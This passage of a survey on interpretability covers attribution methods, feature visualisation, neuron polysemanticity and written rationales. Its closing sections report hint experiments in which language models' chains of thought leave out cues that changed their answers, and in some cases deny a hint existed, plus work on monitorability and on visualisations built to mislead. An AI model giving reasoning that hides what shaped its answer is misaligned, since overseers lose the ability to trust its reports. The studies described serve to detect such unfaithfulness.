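R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

The factor γ sets the weight of longer paths. The series ends because tokens contribute only to later tokens. In an invented example, an image patch scores 1 for "feathers" and 0.1 for "bird", while "feathers" scores 0.6 for "bird". With γ = 0.5, the direct path from the patch to "bird" contributes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the path through "feathers" contributes 0.5² × 1 × 0.6 = 0.15. The patch therefore gets 0.2, four times the contribution of the direct path alone. In a real example, a police officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct attribution, 51st along the single strongest path, and 2nd when VTRACE added all the paths.

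Third, VTRACE makes image and text scores comparable. It hides all the image tokens, then all the prompt's text tokens, then both, and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. If the falls are 2, 5 and 6, the image's Shapley value is (2 + 6 − 5)/2 = 1.5 and the text's is 4.5. VTRACE then scales the image scores to make up a quarter of the total.

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on an eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They removed or restored tokens in ranked order and measured the likelihood of the original response. A good ranking has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. These are the results for image and text tokens together on MMStar, one of six sets of visual questions:

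| Method | How it scores tokens | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | Replaces tokens repeatedly | 0.371 | 0.325 |
| HETA | Combines attention, second derivatives and masking | 0.489 | 0.245 |
| Attention rollout | Multiplies attention matrices | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| FlowTracer | Models flow through an attention graph | 0.506 | 0.226 |
| IFR | Follows routes through the model's components | 0.507 | 0.222 |
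| AttnLRP | Propagates relevance | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| FlashTrace | Traces back a limited number of steps | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| VTRACE | Adds up all paths and rescales image scores | 0.581 | 0.180 |

Across the six sets, VTRACE raised insertion scores by 7.1% and lowered deletion scores by 18.0%. It performed better for both correct and incorrect answers. Most of the gain came from adding up paths. Removing that step lowered the average insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470, but removing rescaling lowered it only to 0.602. The rescaling step measures changes in the response's likelihood, as does the test, but its small effect suggests that this overlap does not explain the result.

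VTRACE also needed less memory than AttnLRP, 31 GB compared with 87 GB for about 3,000 tokens. Attributing a whole response instead of one part raised the typical running time only from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds. Yuan and colleagues have not yet tested VTRACE on questions with several images or on long agent tasks.

### Keeping evidence against a class

Because VTRACE discards negative scores, it cannot show what counted against an answer. Grad-CAM has the same limitation. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, introduced bidirectional class activation maps, or BiCAM, to keep this evidence for vision transformers. These models often have an extra "class token" that gathers information from all the patches for the final prediction. For each patch, BiCAM computes:

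attention from the class token × (value vector · gradient of the class logit)

BiCAM takes the gradient with respect to the attention output at the class token. It sums the results over all heads in the last two-thirds of the layers and never sets negative values to zero. A patch with an attention weight of 0.3 and a dot product of 2 gets +0.6, and one with a weight of 0.2 and a dot product of −1.5 gets −0.3.

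In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" was positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" was the reverse. A negative score means that a tiny change in the direction of the patch's contribution would lower the logit. Removing the zebra would not necessarily raise the model's confidence in "tusker".

BiCAM did somewhat better than the strongest alternative in removal tests, scoring 0.463 against 0.427 on photographs with several objects. Its positive regions also overlapped slightly more with the right object, 0.370 against 0.356. But that overlap depends on softening the attention weights with a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, it was 0.105. Su and Luo chose the temperature on the same collection of photographs, so the comparison probably overstates BiCAM's performance.

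### Which architectures the methods can handle

Many newer vision models change the parts that these methods rely on. Swin restricts attention to small windows and merges patches between stages. PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values, and EfficientViT replaces softmax with a linear operation that takes less compute.

| Method | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Softmax attention across the whole input; a class token for image classification | Swin, PVT and EfficientViT |
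| Grad-CAM | A final grid that still matches positions in the image | Runs on EfficientViT but locates objects poorly |
| Original relevance propagation | A rule for every module | Standard and newer vision transformers |
| AttnLRP | Standard transformer blocks | No published rules for windowed, reduced or linear attention |
| VTRACE | Attention weights and value vectors | Models without attention weights |
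| BiCAM | Attention weights, values and gradients | Needs changes for models without a class token, such as Swin |

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) found that extending AttnLRP to five newer models, using ordinary gradients wherever it had no rule, made the total relevance either collapse to zero deep in the network or grow several times over. The heatmaps still located objects well, because a map whose scores add up to zero still has a brightest point. The fault is therefore not visible in the heatmap, but checking the total relevance at each layer reveals it.

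Their method, HiLRP, breaks attention into four kinds of operation (linear maps, products, normalisation or gating, and reordering) and gives each its own rule, so it doesn't need a new rule for every module. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) also attaches rules to basic operations. On EfficientViT, the brightest point of HiLRP's map fell on the object in 97% of images, compared with 55% for Grad-CAM. HiLRP still needs an extension for some hybrids of convolution and attention, such as MobileViT, and another rule for state-space models, which replace attention with a running summary of the tokens so far. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) had already adapted relevance propagation to Mamba, a family of state-space models used for language.

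## Visualising what units inside a network respond to

Attribution can show that a neuron contributed to a particular answer, as the "cold" neuron did to "Arctic". Finding out what the neuron responds to in general requires feature visualisation, which uses either synthetic or real inputs.

### Synthesising an image

Synthesis works by activation maximisation, which is gradient ascent on the pixels. The weights stay fixed while the software repeatedly changes the image x in the direction that raises the unit's activation a:

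new x = x + η × ∂a/∂x, where η is the step size

Suppose a unit computes x₁ − x₂ for two neighbouring pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. At a uniform grey of (0.5, 0.5), its activation is 0 and the gradient is (1, −1). One step of size 0.1 along the gradient changes the pixels to (0.6, 0.4) and raises the activation to 0.2. After five steps the pixels are (1, 0), white next to black, so the unit responds to an edge.

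Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied this to Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet), a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photographs. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a target. It can be a neuron at one position, a channel (the same filter at every position), a direction (a weighted combination of neurons) or a class logit. Most of their images target channels.
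2. Start from random noise.
3. Shift, rescale and rotate the image slightly at random, then take a step up the gradient.
4. Repeat, in their case 2,560 times.

Without the random changes in step 3 or some other constraint, the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly. Part of the cause seems to be layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Researchers have used three kinds of constraint to keep the image readable:

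| Constraint | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalty | Blurs the image at each step, or penalises differences between neighbouring pixels | Also suppresses real edges |
| Random transformations | The image must activate the unit even when slightly shifted, rotated or rescaled | Works best alongside a limit on fine detail |
| Learned prior | A generative model produces the image, which keeps it realistic | Hard to tell which parts come from the network and which from the generative model |

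Olah and colleagues relied on shifting the image by up to 16 pixels ("jitter"), rescaling it by up to 5% and rotating it by up to 5 degrees. A pattern that depends on exact pixel alignment stops activating the unit after a small shift, while an eye or a curve still activates it.

Olah and colleagues also stopped adjusting pixels directly. An image is a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and they adjusted the strength of each wave instead, scaled so that fine detail builds up more slowly. They treated colours in a similar way, because a pixel's red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together. These changes affect which image gradient ascent reaches, though not which image activates the unit most. The results looked much better, but the researchers could not tell whether the new coordinates only sped up the search or also acted as a constraint.

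A single synthetic image can give the wrong idea of what a unit responds to. For one unit, the image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When several images were generated together and optimised to differ from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. Photographs supported this, since the unit also responded to a spoon with a texture and colour similar to fur.

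### Real images and labelled concepts

To find top-activating examples, researchers run a dataset of images through the network and sort them by how strongly they activate the unit. These images are realistic and varied, and researchers can also include ones that activate the unit more weakly. But photographs often show other things alongside whatever activates the unit. If most birds in the dataset sit on branches, most of the top images for a unit that detects feathers will also show branches, whereas a synthetic image might show only feathers.

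With either method, a person still has to put a name to what the images share. *Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), automates this with a dataset that labels over a thousand visual concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. It then marks the areas above that level in every image (the mask M) and compares them with the areas labelled with a concept (L):

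overlap = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|, summed over the images

Suppose a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels in total, the label "wing" covers 1,500, and 400 pixels are in both. The overlap is 400/(1,000 + 1,500 − 400) = 0.19. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its overlap exceeds 0.04, so this unit is a wing detector. The threshold is low enough that the unit would still pass with only 100 shared pixels, an overlap of 100/2,400 = 0.042, although 90% of its masked pixels would lie outside any wing. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not how networks ranked.

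Human raters also judged whether the labels fitted the units of a network trained to recognise places. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones in the last convolutional layer, but only 37% and 82% in the first, partly because the dataset had few words for simple patterns. A unit that responds to something missing from the dataset gets a low score however clear its role is.

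Another of their experiments tested whether individual units differ from arbitrary directions in a layer's activation space. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures of those units, using a rotation that the next layer could undo, so the network's outputs stayed the same. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Concepts therefore align with single units far more often than with arbitrary directions. Olah and colleagues had a similar impression from their own images, in which random directions often looked meaningful, but less often than units did.

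Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, start from a concept instead of a unit. To study stripes, a researcher records a layer's activations for striped photographs and for random ones, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept vector is the direction in which the classifier's "striped" score rises fastest. Its dot product with the gradient of the "zebra" logit shows whether a small move towards stripes would raise that logit. If the vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient is (2, −1), the dot product is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. The result is positive, so the move would raise the logit. Unlike Network Dissection, this method measures an effect on the output.

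### Can people predict activations from the images?

If a visualisation shows what a unit responds to, people who have seen it should be able to predict the unit's activation on new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel of Inception V1 and nine that minimally activated it, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more. The reference images were either synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method or real photographs, which served as a simple baseline.

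| Reference images | Correct, first experiment (10 people) | Correct, second experiment (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 72% |
| Photographs | 92% | 91% |

The synthetic images helped people do better than the 50% expected from guessing, but photographs helped more. People were also faster and more confident with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels hand-picked for their clear visualisations gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones. Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs, but Borowski and colleagues argue that the explanation is meant to show how units behave on natural images.

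The experimenters made the task as easy as they could by taking the two test photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's activations. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task on a much larger scale and also made it harder. They tested 767 units in nine models and collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 online workers. About 76,000 of those responses passed quality checks. The models ranged from Inception V1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

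With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Larger models and larger datasets did not improve their accuracy, which was slightly lower for the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than for Inception V1. For all nine models, people did better with photographs than with synthetic images.

A further test on two of the models replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which is still very high. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. People had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme inputs but had learned little about the rest of its behaviour.

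### Visualisations unrelated to behaviour

A developer can also deliberately make a unit's visualisation misrepresent what the unit responds to. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) did this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using much the same method that had been used to manipulate the explanations from LIME and SHAP. They trained a detector to tell photographs from the images that arise during synthesis, and built it into Inception V1. In one example, a new unit copies the "feather" unit when the input is a photograph and the "doughnut" unit when the input is synthetic. Its visualisation shows doughnuts, although in photographs it responds only to feathers. Doing this for every unit in the last layer scrambled all the visualisations but lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A variant of the method made units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

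A second method needs no detector. Synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues gave another network, ResNet-50, extra components that stay at zero unless activation exceeds the level photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change.

They accept that such deception may be rare in practice, so they also examined the original Inception V1. For each class, they compared the activations that the synthetic image caused in every layer with those that photographs caused. A score of 1 meant the two were as similar as photographs of the same class, and 0 meant they were as similar as photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 for the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the middle of the network, a synthetic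 "cat" had about as much in common with photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza did. This evidence covers only one visualisation method and one network, but much of the early work used both.

Their theorems concern what anyone could infer from a perfect visualisation, meaning the inputs with the highest and lowest activation and the activation at each. Even for linear units this is too little. Take two units with inputs between 0 and 1:

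- unit A = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂
- unit B = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

A and B both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical. At (1, 0), however, A is 0.9 and B is 0.1. Someone who sees only the visualisation cannot tell whether the activation there is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Geirhos and colleagues prove the same for neural networks in general. Without knowing more about the unit, the best guaranteed prediction for a new input is the midpoint between the two extremes.

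This is a worst case, as with the impossibility theorem for attributions. The 82% in the first experiment with human participants shows that visualisations of ordinary units carry some information. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, then confirming these by other means.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A further problem is that some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to unrelated things. The standard example is unit 55 in the mixed4e layer of Inception V1, which Olah and colleagues found in 2017 responded to cats, foxes and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts, which does little harm if they rarely occur together. The grouping would then be almost arbitrary, and studying neurons one by one would reveal little. For this reason,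 Anthropic (2023) and others turned to sparse autoencoders.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, helped establish this view as a co-author of *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay on the same network. In October 2026 he rejected the view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), arguing that the famous examples were misread because of the network's architecture and weak visualisation tools.

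Gao Yunyi describes the new analysis of unit 55 by Cammarata's team in *推翻一切！* ("Overturning Everything!", 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that the old method tended to add whiskers and fur to its synthetic images. The team constrained the synthesis to follow activations that real images produce, and looked at what suppresses the unit most. They concluded that it responds to V shapes, including fox faces, the fronts of cars, flames and the jets of a fireboat. Round shapes such as balls and wheels suppress it.

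"V shapes" is a better hypothesis than "cats and cars" because it makes predictions about images that contain neither cats nor cars. But people who look through enough images can often find some shape the images share, so the hypothesis needs to be tested on photographs that weren't used to form it. The two-photograph task would be a suitable test.

The argument about architecture is based on retrained networks. When Cammarata first studied Inception V1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, he found 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one kind, but did not combine unrelated things. Gao reports a more extreme test, in which Cammarata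 cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If superposition were at work, neurons in such a small layer should be jumbled, but all ten were readable, and one had replaced ten separate curve detectors.

Earlier evidence suggested that a model's architecture affects how easily people can interpret its neurons. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, changing one non-linear function in a language model raised the share of neurons that people could quickly interpret from 35% to 60%, though it may have done so by hiding other features.

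The 99–100% figure is hard to reconcile with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that modern designs are no more readable than Inception V1, but the two results measure different things. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from many layers and scored the predictions online workers made after seeing standard visualisations. Cammarata's figure covers one layer and is based on what his team could interpret with newer tools. Zimmermann and colleagues had allowed that better explanation methods might show that existing models are already readable.

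### How thresholds change the estimates

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. A neuron in Qwen3-32B can have positive or negative activations, and he treats each sign, or "pole", separately. In a preliminary audit, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an older language model were interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

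He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final inputs might call them unrelated.

These percentages depend on several choices, as Cammarata explains. One is how weak an activation can be and still count. His example is a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its activation reaches 10 for the Titanic, 4 for other voyages and 2 for steam engines. If the cut-off is half the maximum, the neuron has one subject. At 30% of the maximum it has two, and at 15% it has three.

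A percentile cut-off can make the neuron look less focused than a cut-off at half the maximum would. If the neuron responds strongly to one token in 10,000, the top 0.1% of its activations contains nine weaker activations for every strong one.

Whether a neuron responds to one concept or several also depends on what counts as one concept. The Titanic, other voyages and steam engines could count as one concept or three, and the same idiom in two languages could count as one or two. Cammarata considers the exact score unimportant and cares more about whether a neuron's inputs belong together for a reason. Looking only at strong activations in some small samples, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at outputs instead and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated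 concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

Ignoring weak activations is reasonable only if they barely affect the model's predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many small "expert" networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. They also wrote descriptions of neurons. Using these, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, much like using the most extreme photographs. They agree with Cammarata that most neurons have one dominant role, but say some are polysemantic.

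*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that this test left one always-active network in the model untouched. When that network is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. The same study measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear role, explaining how they work together on a single token would still be a very large task.

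Some of the criticism concerns this gap between knowing what neurons respond to and understanding the model. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who puts the understood share of the best models' inner workings below 0.01%. His figure is compatible with the 90% estimate, because a person can know what each neuron responds to without knowing what the network computes with those neurons. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay itself little more than a hunch. The 90% estimate still lacks an independent check, but inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

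## Producing rationales in words

With heatmaps and feature visualisations, users must put the reason for a prediction into words themselves, whereas a rationale gives the reason in words. A rationale can be a passage selected from the input or newly written text. Selecting a passage has the advantage that a developer can build the network so that the part making the prediction receives only that passage.

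### Selecting words from the input

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability, then keeps or drops the word at random with that probability. A predictor receives only the words that remain. Nobody marks the right passages in the training data. The two networks learn from the labels alone, by minimising

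cost = (prediction − label)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between keeping and dropping)

The first term requires the selected words to be enough for the prediction, a property called "sufficiency" in removal tests. The second term keeps the selection short, and the third favours phrases over scattered words. For example, if λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.02, the combined penalty from the second and third terms is 2 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.06 for two neighbouring words in the middle of a review, and 2 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.10 for two separate words.

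Ordinary gradients cannot train the selector, because it either keeps or drops each word. Lei and colleagues sample a few selections for each text and weight each one's update by its loss. If two samples have losses of 0.05 and 0.40, the second update gets eight times the weight, and the selector becomes less likely to repeat that selection. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) reused the design with the "Gumbel trick", a smooth approximation to the random choice, to make training faster and more stable.

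Lei and colleagues tested the method on 1.5 million beer reviews in which people had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. For about 1,000 reviews, they also had labels showing which sentences discussed which aspect. They measured precision, the share of selected words that came from sentences about the aspect being predicted.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
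| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Selector and predictor | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

The comparison is fair because all three methods selected about the same number of words. It is also reasonably demanding, because ratings for different aspects are correlated, so a remark about taste helps to predict the score for appearance. But precision measures only plausibility, meaning agreement with human readers.

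### How the two networks can collude

The predictor uses only the selected words, but the selector processes the whole text and can encode what it finds in its choice of words. Suppose it keeps a single "the" from favourable reviews and a single "and" from unfavourable ones. The predictor can learn that "the" means five stars and "and" means one. Its predictions are then accurate even though the selected words don't explain the ratings.

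The cost function even favours the one-word code. With the values above, selecting the six-word phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", one of Lei and colleagues' examples, has a cost of 6 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.10, compared with 0.05 for the one-word code. The precision figures show that training did not produce a code this crude, but they cannot rule out a subtler one, in which the selector keeps words from the right sentence and signals the rating by which of those words it keeps.

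In a milder failure, which doesn't require a code between the selector and the predictor, the selector happens to favour uninformative words early in training and the predictor adapts to them. Switching to better words may then raise the loss for a while.

One check is to train another predictor separately, on full reviews, and give it the selected passages. This predictor has never learned the code, so it could not predict the rating from "the". The check is imperfect because a six-word fragment is an unusual input for a network trained on full reviews. Removal methods have the same problem. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) is part of later work that tries to keep the selection aligned with the full input.

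### Writing explanations of images

Methods that explain a prediction by selecting words from the input don't work for photographs. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a network to write sentences about why a photograph shows a particular species of bird. They distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how the model reached its output (for example, that a certain filter had a high activation), from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output (for example, that the bird has red eyes). They chose justification because it is more useful to people who know nothing about computer vision, so they did not design their system to describe the classifier's computation.

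The writing network receives features of the photograph and the predicted species, and produces one word at a time. Its loss has two parts:

loss = relevance loss − λ × expected reward

The relevance loss is low when the network gives a high probability to each word of a sentence that a person wrote about the photograph. Training on this loss alone would produce captions such as "A large bird with a white neck and black back in the water." This describes a western grebe correctly, but much of it would also fit a Laysan albatross. The reward is therefore the probability that a separate classifier, which sees only the sentence, gives to the correct species. If the caption gets a reward of 0.1 and a sentence mentioning the grebe's red eye gets 0.5, training makes the second more likely. As with Lei and colleagues' selector, training relies on sampling, here of whole sentences.

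The reward is only a rough guide, because the sentence classifier named the right species for just 22% of unseen human sentences, compared with 0.5% expected from random guessing among the 200 species. Many of the sentences would fit several species, since people wrote them as descriptions, not as reasons for a classification.

Hendricks and colleagues note that giving the network the predicted species can keep it from mistaking a red eye for a red eyebrow. But it also lets the network write "red eye" because grebes usually have one, even if the eye is hidden in this photograph. A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), extracts phrases such as "feathers are speckled" and uses another model to check whether each one appears in the image. This catches invented details but doesn't show that the classifier used the real ones. To test that, someone would have to cover the eye and run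 the classifier again.

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, added a heatmap to the text. Their system answers a question about an image, such as "Is this a healthy meal?", and then explains the answer. For one photograph it answered "no" and mentioned the hot dog and toppings, and the heatmap highlighted the hot dog. To train the system, Park and colleagues collected about 42,000 written explanations for 33,000 questions and answers. The data included pairs of similar images for which the same question had different answers. These pairs help to expose a system that has memorised which evidence usually goes with a type of question.

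The answering network runs first. An explanation network then takes the image, the question and the answer, computes attention weights over a 14-by-14 grid, and generates text based mainly on the regions with the highest weights. The text therefore depends on the same weights that the heatmap shows. Both are less closely tied to the answer, because the answering network uses its own attention weights and the explanation network computes a new set afterwards.

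The explanations were still useful. When people had to judge whether the system's answer was right, explanations raised their accuracy from 57.5% to 70.0%.

### Explaining before or after the prediction

Text allows a cleaner comparison of the two orders. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) adds human explanations to a standard dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to say whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the label is "contradiction", and the human explanation is that holding a stick means using one's hands.

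The predict-then-explain network chooses a label and then writes an explanation for it. It is trained to imitate what people wrote for the correct label, regardless of why it chose that label. This matters because the dataset contains shortcuts. "Nobody" and "sleeping", for example, appear mostly in contradictions, and an earlier study found that a network could get 67% of labels right from the second sentence alone. A network that picks "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping" can still write that a person cannot sleep and run at the same time, because people write such explanations. The explanation would be fluent and correct but have no connection to the prediction.

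Camburu and colleagues trained another network to write explanations from the second sentence alone. It explained about 7 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, while a similar network labeled 66 correctly. They conclude that shortcuts help much less with explanations than with labels. But this also means that a correct explanation is weak evidence of how a network chose its label, because a network that sees both sentences can use the first one for the explanation and a shortcut for the label.

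In explain-then-predict, one network writes the explanation and a second chooses the label from that explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete ones.

| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59% | 49.8% |
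| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Much of the gap between 35% and 64% comes from adding attention to the network that writes the explanation, rather than from the order of prediction and explanation. The researchers also tuned the predict-then-explain network for accurate labels and the other two for good explanations. So even the 15-point gap between the first two rows doesn't isolate the effect of the order, and it is based on 100 or fewer graded explanations per row.

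The structure of explain-then-predict models provides a better argument for faithfulness. The second network sees only the text written by the first, so the label depends on that text. The text would be a faithful account of the last step if it affected the label by giving reasons.

### When a rationale leaks the label

The explanation may instead work by giving away the answer. Camburu and colleagues found that a network could recover the correct label from the human explanation alone 96.83% of the time. The phrasing often reveals the label. For example, "Leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it" goes with entailment, and "child does not imply daughter" goes with neutral. A network could read the label from "implies" or "does not imply" and ignore the rest. The first network could also choose a label by a shortcut and then write the matching phrase. This resembles the selector's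 code, except that both networks learn it from human writing.

The results fit this concern. The best explain-then-predict system got about 82% of labels right but only about 64% of explanations, so some correct labels must have come from faulty explanations.

Leakage also distorts tests of simulatability, which measure how well someone can predict the model's output with the help of the explanation. An explanation that states the output would get a perfect score. Leakage-adjusted simulatability deals with this by separating cases where the explanation alone gives away the output from cases where it does not. It measures how much the explanation improves predictions in each group, then averages the two results.

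In an invented example, explanations reveal the model's output for 80 of 100 sentence pairs. Adding the explanations to the input raises the accuracy of people's guesses about the output from 70% to 95% for those 80 pairs, and leaves it at 60% for the other 20. The ordinary gain, averaged over all pairs, is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 0 = 20 points. The adjusted gain weights the two groups equally and is (25 + 0)/2 = 12.5 points. The explanations didn't improve guesses in the second group, which suggests that they help only by revealing the answer. The adjustment is a compromise, since a good explanation of a simple case will often make the answer obvious too.

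### Chain of thought and the hint experiments

A chain of thought is text that a language model produces before its answer. Wei and colleagues introduced it as a prompting method to improve performance on hard problems, and developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write such text at length. It resembles explain-then-predict but offers a weaker guarantee, because the model still has access to the question when it produces the answer, so the answer need not depend on the reasoning.

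To find out whether the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer, researchers plant an influence of their own:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the one in the hint.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint. Their share is the disclosure rate.

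Suppose a model correctly answers that a litre of milk weighs more than a litre of cream. When the line "A professor thinks it is the cream" is added to the question, the model writes that cream must weigh more because it is thicker and richer than milk. The reasoning is plausible, and a reader would blame the mistake on bad physics rather than the hint. If 200 of 1,000 answers change in this way and 50 of those 200 chains mention the professor, the disclosure rate is 25%. Some answers would have changed anyway, because models pick their words partly at random, so a careful experiment also asks the question several times without the hint.

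*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with the founding demonstration, in 2023, that modern language models' stated reasoning can omit what influenced their answers. When the researchers added text that suggested a particular answer, the models' answers shifted substantially, but the reasoning did not mention the suggestion. Later work on reasoning models found cases in which a model denied that there was any hint and still gave the answer the hint suggested.

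*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared reasoning models from Qwen, Google and DeepSeek with seven ordinary models, using cues such as a professor's opinion, an argument for the wrong answer, or incorrect worked examples. The ordinary models rarely mentioned the cue. The reasoning models mentioned it more often on average, though the rate varied greatly between cues.

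How much more often depends on the experiment. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the hint in 39% of the answers that the hint had influenced. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and found a rate of 74.8%, which still leaves about a quarter of the influenced answers with no mention of the hint. It gives three likely reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the tests, and its automatic judge counted a broader range of statements as disclosure. A single disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judge were used.

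The DeepSeek study also paired chains of thought that mentioned the cue with ones that did not. The one that did not mention it was shorter in 69% to 82% of pairs, depending on the model. Training that rewards brevity could therefore reduce disclosure without anyone intending it. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues likewise found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor.

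Researchers disagree about what it means when a chain of thought omits the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the view in its title, while *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The second position has some force, because every explanation shorter than the full computation omits something. The hint may have made the model more likely to reason about thickness, and that reasoning may then have produced the answer. The text would then describe a real step but leave out what prompted it. But a user deciding whether to trust the answer needs to know about the professor. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) argues that chains of thought can also be unfaithful without planted hints.

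### Testing written reasoning

A hint test detects one kind of omission. Other tests change the reasoning itself or the part of the input that the rationale cites.

| Test | What to do | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the reasoning off early and ask for the answer | The answer is usually the same | The model can do these steps without writing them, and the text still describes them correctly |
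| Corruption | Insert a mistake, such as 12 × 7 = 94, and let the model continue | The final answer does not change | The model corrected the mistake |
| Paraphrase | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning | The answer changes | The new wording lost a detail |
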